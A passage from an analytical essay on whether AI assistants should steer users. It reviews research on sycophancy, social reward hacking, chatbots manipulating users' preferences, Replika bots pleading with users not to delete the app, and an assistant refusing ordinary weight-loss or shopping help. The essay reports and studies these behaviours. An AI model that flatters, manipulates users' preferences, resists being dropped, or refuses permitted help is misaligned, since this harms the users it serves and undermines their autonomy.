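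Askell and colleagues also use a test other than endorsement. Claude can treat reliance as a problem when it can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in the user's interest. A widower who has thought about his life and prefers an AI companion to people passes the endorsement test, but he may fail the other one if Claude assumes that everybody needs friends. Askell and colleagues reduce this danger by warning Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want, but the warning doesn't settle which test should take priority. They also hope that people will leave their conversations with Claude feeling better off, and the woman in the reassurance case already does so every evening.

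Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude, put precision ahead of accessibility, and remarked that some of its topics may interest human readers less. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany finds this assumption about readers neither obvious nor explained, and thinks Anthropic should have produced a version better suited to the public. His concern is transparency, but the point also counts against any claim that users endorse the document's influence on them, because people can't reflect on an influence they have never heard of.

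The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* objects to the human terms in which Anthropic describes Claude, such as its "existence" and "well-being", because believing that a chatbot is conscious already affects some users psychologically. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned from human writing and will probably reason in human concepts anyway. That may justify the language as a training method, but it doesn't address the effect on users. The woman will probably endorse more reliance on something she thinks is a friend who cares about her than on something she thinks is a program, so Anthropic's choice of words can affect the approval it appeals to.

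### When the influence runs through a relationship

Endorsement becomes harder to interpret once people feel they have a relationship with an AI system. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers usually treat what a person wants as fixed and independent of the system meant to provide it. In a long relationship, the system changes both what the person wants and how they judge whether they are getting it. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean making AI systems serve human goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

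Kirk and colleagues begin with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to, and felt "emotionally hijacked". They compare such cases to reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose, as a cleaning robot might if it knocked over vases to have more to clean. An AI companion could similarly use social cues to get longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings while harming the user's long-term well-being. The researchers call this social reward hacking. Their examples include flattery, and Replika chatbots that tried to talk users out of deleting the app. People also accept advice more readily from those they feel close to, so the same suggestion may have more effect after six months of conversations than on the first day.

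Kirk and colleagues worry most about social reward hacking that neither the company nor the user intends. People can recognise a swindler and defend themselves, but in this case there may be no plan for them to discover.

Drawing on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships, they suggest that a well-designed AI system could help someone become more of the person she wants to be, by giving her relevant information and sound arguments if she seeks them. They also want tools that help users recognise patterns they would not endorse on reflection if they knew about them. For the woman in the reassurance case, such a tool might be a monthly count of the evenings on which she asked about her partner. She may not know how often she asks, and she could decide for herself what to think of it.

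All this is a proposal for research. Kirk and colleagues note that much of the evidence on how people respond to computers comes from single-session experiments, so nobody yet knows how strong these effects become over months or years.

### Help measured against a person's own plan

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a more exact account of what it means to help someone on her own terms. They start from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or having friends. They hold that everyone is entitled to a basic minimum of these abilities, and above that minimum they measure help against the person's own life plan.

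London and Heidari distinguish between two sets of a person's preferences. The first, v, reflects her informed and considered idea of a good life. The second, u, covers any other preferences she may act on, such as a strong passing desire. Following u does no harm when she chooses a pencil, but when she follows it against v in an important choice, they call this a breakdown in agency. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would be an example.

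The considered preferences v give each way of living a separate score for each of her goals. Let M be the best ways of living open to her before she deals with an AI system, meaning those that no other available way beats, and let Q′ be all the ways open to her afterwards. An acceptable interaction has to satisfy

$$\forall b \in M\ \ \exists b' \in Q' : \ v(b') \succeq v(b)$$

where ⪰ means "scores at least as high on every goal". In words, for each of the best lives she could have had before, she must still be able to have one that is at least as good in every respect. The interaction counts as assistance if at least one of these lives has also become better.

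Suppose the woman has two goals, closeness to her partner and peace of mind, and scores each from 0 to 10. At first she could have a life that scores 7 for closeness and 4 for peace of mind, or a calmer one that scores (4, 7). After a year of nightly reassurance she can have (4, 9), but she has lost the (7, 4) option because she no longer dares to raise anything awkward with him. Her best total has risen from 11 to 13. The year still fails London and Heidari's test, because no life now open to her offers as much closeness as the one she lost. Since the test is based on the options she has rather than the one she chooses, it can detect a lost ability in a user who has no complaints.

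London and Heidari accept paternalism in rare cases. In an example much like Mill's damaged bridge, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train although he wants to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. London and Heidari consider this justified under four conditions:

- the helper knows what the person would choose after informed consideration;
- the person is missing a fact that would lead him to choose it;
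- the helper has no chance to tell him in time;
- the burden on him doesn't outweigh the risk of his missing out.

A chatbot will rarely meet the third condition, since it can nearly always tell the user what it knows. By this standard, the assistant can't justify secretly steering the woman away from her habit. London and Heidari look more favourably on restrictions people set for themselves, like Ana's request that Ben keep her phone until breakfast. One of their examples is software that makes someone solve maths problems before he can send a message, to stop him from messaging while drunk.

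Their model treats a person's values as fixed, and they leave changing values to later work. If the year of evenings has also taught the woman not to care about closeness, the first score is no longer included. The score of her best life then rises from 7 to 9, and the year counts as assistance.

### How influence can produce its own approval

Carroll and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, she eats badly, and she ends up sincerely satisfied and glad of the influence. She would endorse it if the company asked her then, even though the Alice who made the request might have been horrified.

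To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues describe a person by a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The world is in state s, and the system takes an action a. The action can change both the world and the person, with probabilities

$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

The reward function R<sub>θ</sub> also depends on θ, so two selves can score the same event differently. Sometimes no way of behaving is best according to every self the person might become, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. More data about the person would not remove the ambiguity, because they find no neat solution even when they assume complete knowledge of what each self wants.

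In an invented example, Marek has moved to a new city and talks to an AI assistant most evenings. The assistant could leave his way of life alone. It could become such agreeable company that he gradually stops wanting to meet people. Or it could keep urging him to join things, through some awkward months, until he becomes a sociable man who sings in a choir. Marek currently finds people who join choirs tiresome. He scores each option from 0 to 10 now, and the man he would become under that option scores it afterwards.

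| | Present self | Resulting self | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Drift into solitary companionship | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Demanding growth | 4 | 9 | 4 |

If the present self decides, the assistant leaves Marek alone. That protects him from drift, but it rules out any change he doesn't already value. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns its goals from a man with unhealthy patterns of thought. If he endorses those patterns at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them without it. Serving the present self can also harm the later one. Another of their characters, Derek, dreams of being a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life.

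If the lonely man rates each outcome as the person he has become, drift and growth both score 9. A system trained on that score has no reason to prefer growth and may well choose drift, since agreeing with him is easier than getting him through a first choir rehearsal. Carroll and colleagues think standard preference training resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after it has already influenced them.

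Taking the lower of the two scores gives 6, 2 and 4, so the assistant again does nothing. One of Carroll and colleagues' proposals gives the same result. It allows a policy only if every possible self considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing, and Marek's present self scores both kinds of influence below 6. This rule guards against harm to any self, but in many situations it permits only inaction.

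A weighted average looks like an easy way out. If the resulting self gets weight w and the present self gets 1 − w, the totals are

$$\text{none} = 6 \qquad \text{drift} = 2 + 7w \qquad \text{growth} = 4 + 5w$$

Growth then beats the other two whenever w is above 0.4 and below 1. But suppose the assistant flatters Marek just enough more that the solitary man scores his life 10 instead of 9. Drift now gets 2 + 8w and beats growth whenever w is above two-thirds. The average therefore rewards a system for making the changed person more pleased with the change. Averaging also treats a 9 from one self as equal to a 9 from another.

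In the table, each resulting Marek scores only the path that produced him. The solitary Marek might give the choir a 2, and the sociable Marek might give solitary companionship the same score. We can't tell from the scores alone which of them to believe. Carroll and colleagues make this point by keeping the mathematics of an example and changing its story, which can make objectionable influence seem desirable. If the assistant had taught Marek to enjoy solitude after a painful divorce, many people would approve, even though the scores would still be 2 and 9.

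### Possible repairs

A company could ask Marek whether he approves before the influence starts, halfway through, at the end, and again after a month without the assistant. The month away seems especially useful because it shows whether his approval outlasts the conversations that produced it. But if he misses the assistant badly, he could be dependent on it or could simply have enjoyed its company.

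The company also has to decide how to combine his answers. If one refusal is enough to stop the influence, growth fails again, because Marek gives it only a 4 now and may give it less when he stands alone at his second rehearsal. If each self only has to approve the next small step, drift is allowed. Every month Marek might think a slightly more solitary life would suit him better. He would approve twelve times in a row and end up in a life he would have scored 2 in January.

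Carroll and colleagues also consider judging a system's influence by the standards of the person someone would have become without it. That version of Marek doesn't exist, so nobody can ask him what he values. A system that deferred to him would also give up any improvement in Marek's values that he would not have made without it.

Making the influence reversible would make mistakes less harmful. Marek could switch the assistant back to its old manner, delete its memory of him, or leave without hearing a plea to stay. But the option to leave helps only someone who wants to leave, and drift removes that wish. Carroll and colleagues note that periodically asking people for their current preferences may not help, because those who have already changed may simply ask to stay as they are. The coworkers whose invitations Marek declined in the first year may also have stopped inviting him. Good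 influence is often irreversible too, since he can't easily unlearn that he likes singing with other people.

A better way to distinguish drift from growth is to ask whether a company is open about its method, a test that secret hardship failed. A company could announce that its assistant will encourage users to meet people, but it could hardly announce that the assistant will agree with users until they prefer it to their colleagues. However, a company can disclose only what it knows, and Kirk and colleagues worry most about drift that nobody planned. Knowing about an influence also doesn't always weaken it, as the study of defaults in end-of-life care found.

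These repairs work better together, but they still focus on whether Marek approves of where he ends up. It may be more promising to ask which ways of being changed he approves of. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly, and suggest also scoring the change from one set of preferences to another. That would add something like Frankfurt's second-order desires to the model. Marek could then accept change through argument and experience and refuse change through flattery, even if both led to a 9. He could give this permission today without knowing whether he will ever like choirs.

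A person's preferences about how to change can change too, so an assistant could first wear down their objection to flattery. They might also agree to honest argument and then dislike who they become, though anyone who goes to university or falls in love takes the same risk. Still, an assistant would find it harder to manufacture a person's approval of a method than their approval of a result, because they can approve the method before it has affected them.

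### The reassurance case

An assistant that follows this approach has to judge what the woman would approve of, and its best evidence is what she has told it. If she once mentioned that she hates being the girlfriend who keeps checking, she resembles the unwilling addict. The assistant can answer her honestly, remind her of that remark, and offer to keep its future replies to this question short. An anti-paternalist assistant would wait for her to ask for such a change, whereas this one may propose it, as long as it tells her what it is doing and stops if she objects.

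If she has never said anything relevant, the assistant should ask her whether she likes this routine. It would be better to ask on a calm afternoon, when she has opened the app for another reason, than at midnight, when she will probably approve of anything that soothes her. If she has thought about it and likes the routine, the assistant should go on answering. It could also ask whether any of her friends know about her worries, in line with what Askell and colleagues recommend for emotional support.

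Her approval will be weaker evidence after six months. By then she may say she is happy with the evenings and no longer expects much from her partner, and she might say this whether the conversations had helped her or only lowered her hopes. The assistant could prepare for that in the first week by inviting her to write down what she wants from the relationship and asking whether she would like to reread it in half a year. When she does, she may realise she has given up something important and decide to talk to her partner. She may also conclude that she used to want too much, and the assistant would then have no good grounds for using her earlier note to overrule her.

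## Does what users want from AI serve them?

The case for steering depends partly on whether people often prefer answers from an assistant that leave them worse off. If the answers they want are usually good for them, a company that overrides those wants is interfering for no benefit. The woman in the reassurance case wants to hear every evening that her partner still loves her, and we can't tell from a single evening whether hearing it is good for her. Researchers have run experiments on this question, some lasting weeks, and Anthropic has searched its records of real conversations.

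### People prefer the answer that takes their side

The best-known evidence of a gap between wants and interests concerns sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on three collections of messages:

- In 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more than human advisers, who endorsed it 39% of the time.
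- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The forum had blamed every one of these writers.
- In 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as models affirming users 49% more often than humans do. They seem to mean 49 percentage points, since that is the average of the three figures and the 51% figure can't be a relative increase over the forum's rate of zero. If so, the models endorsed users in about 87% of the advice requests they counted, and the gap between models and humans is much bigger than most readers will take from the summary.

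But they counted only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the user's action, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027. Their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that the pattern holds when they include the other answers. The Reddit test also detects only failures to blame someone who was at fault, so a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and newer models may flatter less.

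Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US to find out how flattering answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own. The table gives the estimated effects of flattery, on scales from 1 to 7.

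| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Making amends could mean apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

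Telling people that a machine wrote the reply probably won't protect them from its influence. In the experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

The size of the effects is hard to interpret, because in the live chat Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in the table may come from the second chatbot making people doubt themselves. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval anyway. Designers may therefore be unable to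 keep an assistant out of users' quarrels by having it take no side.

The researchers had deliberately asked participants for ambiguous quarrels of their own, and nobody had established who was at fault in those either. Some of the people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. If the woman's partner really is neglecting her, an assistant that persuades her to apologise for complaining would count as a success on this measure.

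*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response to the paper, slightly overstates the paper's findings in saying that they show a causal link between alignment strategies and human behaviour. The experiments show that a chatbot's replies can change what people say they intend to do. They don't show what people did afterwards, or what a different training method would have changed.

People also prefer flattery by less than one might expect. Those who discussed their own quarrel rated the chatbot that accused them less than half a point below the one that defended them. The gap might be even smaller for an assistant that is merely frank. However, participants never chose between two chatbots side by side, as people do in preference training.

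Experts can like AI advice too. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared AI answers with the most popular Reddit answers to people seeking advice. The experts ranked the AI answers higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. So users who like AI advice may be right that it is good, at least compared with advice from strangers on the internet. But the experts judged how the advice read, and advice that reads well may not help the person who follows it.

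### Advice that people follow without feeling better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with people after they had talked to an AI. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents and randomly assigned them to nine groups. People in eight groups talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while those in the ninth talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported what they had done and how they felt.

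75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. GPT-4o makes suggestions whatever the topic, and 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed its advice. People followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice about equally often, and even 62% of those with the most severe problems followed it. These are self-reports, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. People also don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted an AI system's moral advice less often when its justification was poor.

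The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires and scales into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so it could easily be zero. The share of people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety rose into the clinical range was also similar in all groups, which matters because an average can hide people who got much worse.

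People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, including in the hobby group, where the advice might be to try a new recipe. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

This study is strong evidence that a single conversation has a lot of influence on what people do, but much weaker evidence that the influence is worthless. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so we can't compare the chatbot with no help or with 20 minutes of advice from a friend. The friend's advice might not improve anybody's well-being three weeks later either. Some advice also takes longer to help. Someone who starts looking for a better job may be more stressed after three weeks and much happier after a year.

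Luettgau and colleagues also tried to improve the advice. Some groups got a version of GPT-4o whose instructions drew on psychological therapies, including cognitive behavioural therapy, and some got a version instructed to suggest concrete actions. Neither change affected well-being. Giving the model personal information about the user helped slightly: well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than without it, and the share who followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. But these users' well-being was still no higher than the hobby group's.

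### Regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Experiments, by contrast, have people use a chatbot they might never have opened otherwise. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the study, and two of the four authors worked there.

They wanted to know how often an assistant undermines people by the users' own standards. On their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with them. A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations with the potential for this:

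- Reality distortion potential means that the assistant could distort what the user believes, for instance by confirming a theory she can't check.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgements over to the assistant, as when she asks it whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential means that she hands over actions that depend on her values, such as writing a message that ends a relationship.

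Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe ratings were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Moderate or severe ratings were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software development, at below 1%. The figure for relationships is closer to 9.5% in Anthropic's own chart.

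Many of these conversations resemble the reassurance case. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, the subject was most often what another person thinks or feels. In one group of severe cases, people asked questions about their partners, such as "does he love me" and "am I wrong", across 15 to more than 200 exchanges. Claude called the partners manipulative or narcissistic and told users to leave or block them. In other conversations, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending.

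The 8% is not a rate of harm, because a user can reach the moderate level for actions by regularly asking "what should I do" about decisions that matter, and plenty of people ask a sister or a close friend the same thing. The ratings are also rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but a program that rated every conversation mild would also be within one level on all but the severe cases.

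Signs of actual harm were much rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

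Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief.

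Part of this finding is true by definition, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people like something at first and regret it later. Sharma and colleagues identified actions that went against a user's values largely by her expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that she regrets a conversation is unlikely to rate it highly. The result about false beliefs doesn't have this problem, and it is more worrying because people who don't know they are mistaken can't report it, so a company that waits for complaints won't find these cases.

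The study also complicates the argument that preference training rewards such answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and picked the one scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This selection made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. Anthropic's reward model therefore didn't favour these replies as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did, but it didn't correct for that preference either.

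Anthropic has an interest in a low count of disempowering conversations, and outsiders can't check the conversations. It also emphasises that users "are not being passively manipulated" and hand over their judgement voluntarily, which puts much of the responsibility on them. But it published several unflattering findings, including that disempowerment potential in rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody knows why. Claude may have changed, different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in it.

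### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

These studies did not follow the same people over many days, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

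The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the chatbots were by using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes. They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, to set the strength and direction of its effect. At λ = +1, the model was warm and chatty, talked about itself, and claimed to have feelings and experiences. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal. Each participant was assigned one of five values of λ for the whole study. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 is about as warm as a chatbot at λ = 0.28.

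Over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points out of 100 more engaging, but not more helpful. They liked moderate warmth best, and very warm versions put some of them off. The lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to a chatbot they hadn't much liked at first.

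Preference training relies on first impressions, so it will overestimate how much people go on enjoying warmth and underestimate how much they go on enjoying a plainer manner. But people still found the warmer versions more engaging at the end of the month, so their preference for warmth was real, though weaker than it first appeared.

As a measure of attachment, participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Users of the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness grew faster over the month. Yet everyone felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and this happened fastest with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to dependence, in which people can go on wanting something that they like less and less. They found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from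 four weeks of use.

The comparison with dependence is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when something ends. A 6-point difference in sadness also falls far short of addiction. A better test would be whether people keep using a chatbot they no longer enjoy, which requires observing them after the study stops asking them to chat.

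The dose was also small. Twenty sessions of 5 to 10 minutes total 100 to 200 minutes, and the widower who talks to his companion app for two hours every night passes that on the second evening. His habit might therefore do much more harm or much more good than the trial could detect. He also chose his app because he was lonely, while most of the participants were ordinary adults whom the researchers had asked to take part, and many probably had little loneliness to relieve.

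### Does a chatbot make people less lonely?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured loneliness in a four-week randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people.

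The trial assigned voices and topics at random, but not how long people used the chatbot, so the association between longer use and loneliness doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely. Someone whose friends are away will probably be lonelier that month and also talk to a chatbot more. The chatbot might be making her lonelier, making no difference, or keeping her from feeling even lonelier. To find out which, researchers would have to assign people at random to heavy or light use. The type of voice and conversation did influence the results, which suggests that the designer's choices matter.

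Other studies find benefits, though most are short-lived. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that three five-minute conversations with a chatbot improved people's well-being compared with writing about the same topics in a journal. De Freitas's research found that a caring chatbot relieves loneliness for the evening but not for the next day. He told Harvard Gazette that the loneliest people benefited most, but that he had tested only what the technology can do, and a company selling it might have other incentives.

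His result suggests that the people who most want a chatbot's company may be the ones it helps most, at least until the next morning. That fits poorly with the idea that people who want such company are mistaken about what is good for them. Whether the help serves them depends on the theory of well-being, as it did for the widower.

Chatbots built for mental health may be the most likely to bring lasting benefit. Some studies have found that they reduce symptoms of depression, but Luettgau and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how effective these chatbots are in the long run. Users also know the goal of these programs and choose them for it, so even a clear success would be better evidence for giving people help they ask for than for steering them unasked.

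### Why a gap is not yet a reason to steer

The studies suggest that people's ratings right after a conversation are not a good guide to what serves them. People prefer replies that make them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, they follow advice that leaves them no better off than small talk, and they later enjoy a friendly chatbot less than their first impression suggested. Anderson and colleagues cite the studies by Cheng and by Luettgau to support their proposed well-being mode.

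All of this evidence covers at most a month per person, so it doesn't show what a year of nightly reassurance does to a relationship. Much of it comes from single-country studies of models that companies have since replaced. The outcomes the researchers measured also need defending as standards for what serves users. Willingness to apologise is good when an apology is due, and a well-being score of the kind Luettgau and colleagues used reveals little about whether someone has been honest with her partner.

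The clearest finding concerns flattery, and a company can act on it without steering anybody. It can stop its assistant from endorsing claims the evidence doesn't support, as OpenAI tried to do when it withdrew an overly flattering update in 2025. An anti-paternalist would ask for the same thing for the sake of honesty. If flattery keeps the woman from giving her partner an apology she owes him, correcting it also protects him, which isn't paternalism.

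The studies that found no lasting benefit provide even less reason to interfere. An evening of television probably doesn't raise anyone's well-being three weeks later, but few people think this entitles a broadcaster to replace a film with something better for viewers. People are entitled to spend their time on things that do them no lasting good. To justify interfering, a company would need evidence of harm, and of serious harm if the user's choice is informed and voluntary. Even then, Feinberg would object that the choice is the user's to make.

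Even when people choose badly, a company still has to show that its alternative is better for them than what they want. There is little sign of this so far. When Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions based on psychological therapies, its users felt no better three weeks later. This is a weak test because it covered only one conversation, and training might achieve more than instructions can.

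Telling people about the gap between what they want from AI and what serves them may be enough. A user who learns that a chatbot's warmth tends to wear off, or that it has heard only her side of a quarrel, can take this into account and still decide for herself. But information has limits. People who thought they were reading a machine's reply were swayed just as easily, and people with false beliefs went on approving of the conversations that had encouraged those beliefs. The first finding is a poor test of whether telling people about the gap works, though, because a reader can know that a machine wrote the reply without knowing that it is flattering her.

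Finally, people differ, and a policy that helps some of them can harm the rest. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who ask for reassurance each night would be better off if the assistant challenged them, by 2 points each on some agreed scale of well-being. The other 70 would be worse off by 1 point each, perhaps because they are going through a bad month and the comfort helps them get through it. These numbers are invented. Challenging everyone gains 60 points and loses 70, so it does slightly more harm than good, even though nearly a third of these people want something that is bad for them. If a share p of users would benefit, the average effect is

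$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

which is positive only when p is more than a third. An assistant that challenged only the right 30 people would gain the whole 60 points. It would have to recognise them from what they type.

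## Can a model tell when to push back, and does it help?

A company that wants its assistant to push back on some users has to show that the assistant can tell which users need it and that pushing back helps them. Supporters of a coaching mode think training can achieve both. Anti-paternalists expect the assistant to misjudge people it hardly knows, and many of those people to ignore it or stop using it. Even if users want things that are bad for them, steering them is justified only if the supporters are right on both points.

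### Respecting decisions and values

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested how well assistants support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting. They had one language model write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six behaviours. Another model graded the answers of 20 assistants by taking points off a maximum of ten. Three of the behaviours concern steering:

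- Avoiding value manipulation: the user cares about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, and has to choose between it and a conventional benefit such as money. The assistant loses points for pushing the money.
- Deferring important decisions: the user asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer. The assistant loses points for deciding.
- Maintaining social boundaries: the user proposes that the assistant become, say, a boyfriend or a financial adviser. The assistant loses points for accepting.

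The 20 assistants averaged 42% of the available points on values, 39% on decisions and 37% on boundaries. Anthropic's models did best at leaving decisions to the user, with 61% against 21% for OpenAI's, and all six were among the top eight on boundaries. But they did worst at leaving unusual values alone, with 23% against 56% for Meta's. That combination would be bad in a coach, because a model could decline to make decisions for a widower who prefers his companion app to people while still nudging him towards a conventional life.

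An anti-paternalist would dispute some of the grading. When asked for a decision, the typical assistant hesitated and then recommended something. It lost points for this, although Mill would not have objected to an opinion the user had asked for. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that reasonable people could also disagree about the boundaries test. When 468 people graded a sample of the answers, each person's grades agreed only weakly with the average of the others' (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The assistants are also from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking of companies may have changed.

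Assistants differ just as much when the user is upset. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) gave Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 three scripted conversations, 100 times each. In each script, a user who has had a terrible day and feels written off at thirty asks for a luxury item that will impress people, a way to meet someone famous, or a way to lose weight, perhaps with drugs and surgery. Lee recorded whether each answer warned that getting these things wouldn't cure the distress, and whether it helped the user get them.

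All three models gave the warning in more than 90% of their answers. Claude never helped, while GPT helped in 91% of its answers and Grok in 99%. Lee calls it "adaptive capitulation" when a model agrees that the world is unfair to the user, then gives detailed help with what it has just advised against.

Lee also considers Claude's refusals a failure, because they assume that the user's goal is illegitimate. That seems right, but the criticism of the other two models seems too harsh. Many friends would tell someone that a bag won't earn them respect and then recommend a good one. Withholding practical weight-loss advice from an adult because she is sad treats ordinary distress as incapacity, which is overly broad soft paternalism.

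Nobody knows how any of these answers would have affected a real person, and the 900 answers cover only three scripted situations. Still, in 100 runs of the luxury script, GPT both warned and helped 60 times, only warned 26 times and only helped 14 times. The user's words were the same every time, so the variation can't reflect any judgement about the user.

### Comfort as the default

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models vary their approach with the situation. They compared popular human replies to 1,280 Reddit requests for advice with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An AI grader sorted the replies into five types: constructive support, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, comfort that enables a bad idea, and harshness that offers no way forward.

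Constructive support made up 46% of the human replies and 91% to 99.8% of the models' replies, depending on the model. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing "persona collapse". It seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In Olmo, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the share of supportive replies rose from 27% before that training to 74% after it.

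Training Olmo to imitate the human replies brought back variety but made the advice worse. When a person had challenged the writer constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitating models' replies were merely harsh. A two-stage method worked better. Olmo first learned from replies it had written itself, many of them with a human reply as a guide to the approach, and then practised while another model scored the quality of its advice.

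Kumar and colleagues also measured how often each version pushed back where an AI judge thought the situation warranted it (a share s) and where the judge thought it didn't (a share u). These rates can go into the invented example in which 30 of 100 people gain 2 points from a challenge and the other 70 lose 1 point:

$$\text{net gain} = 60s - 70u$$

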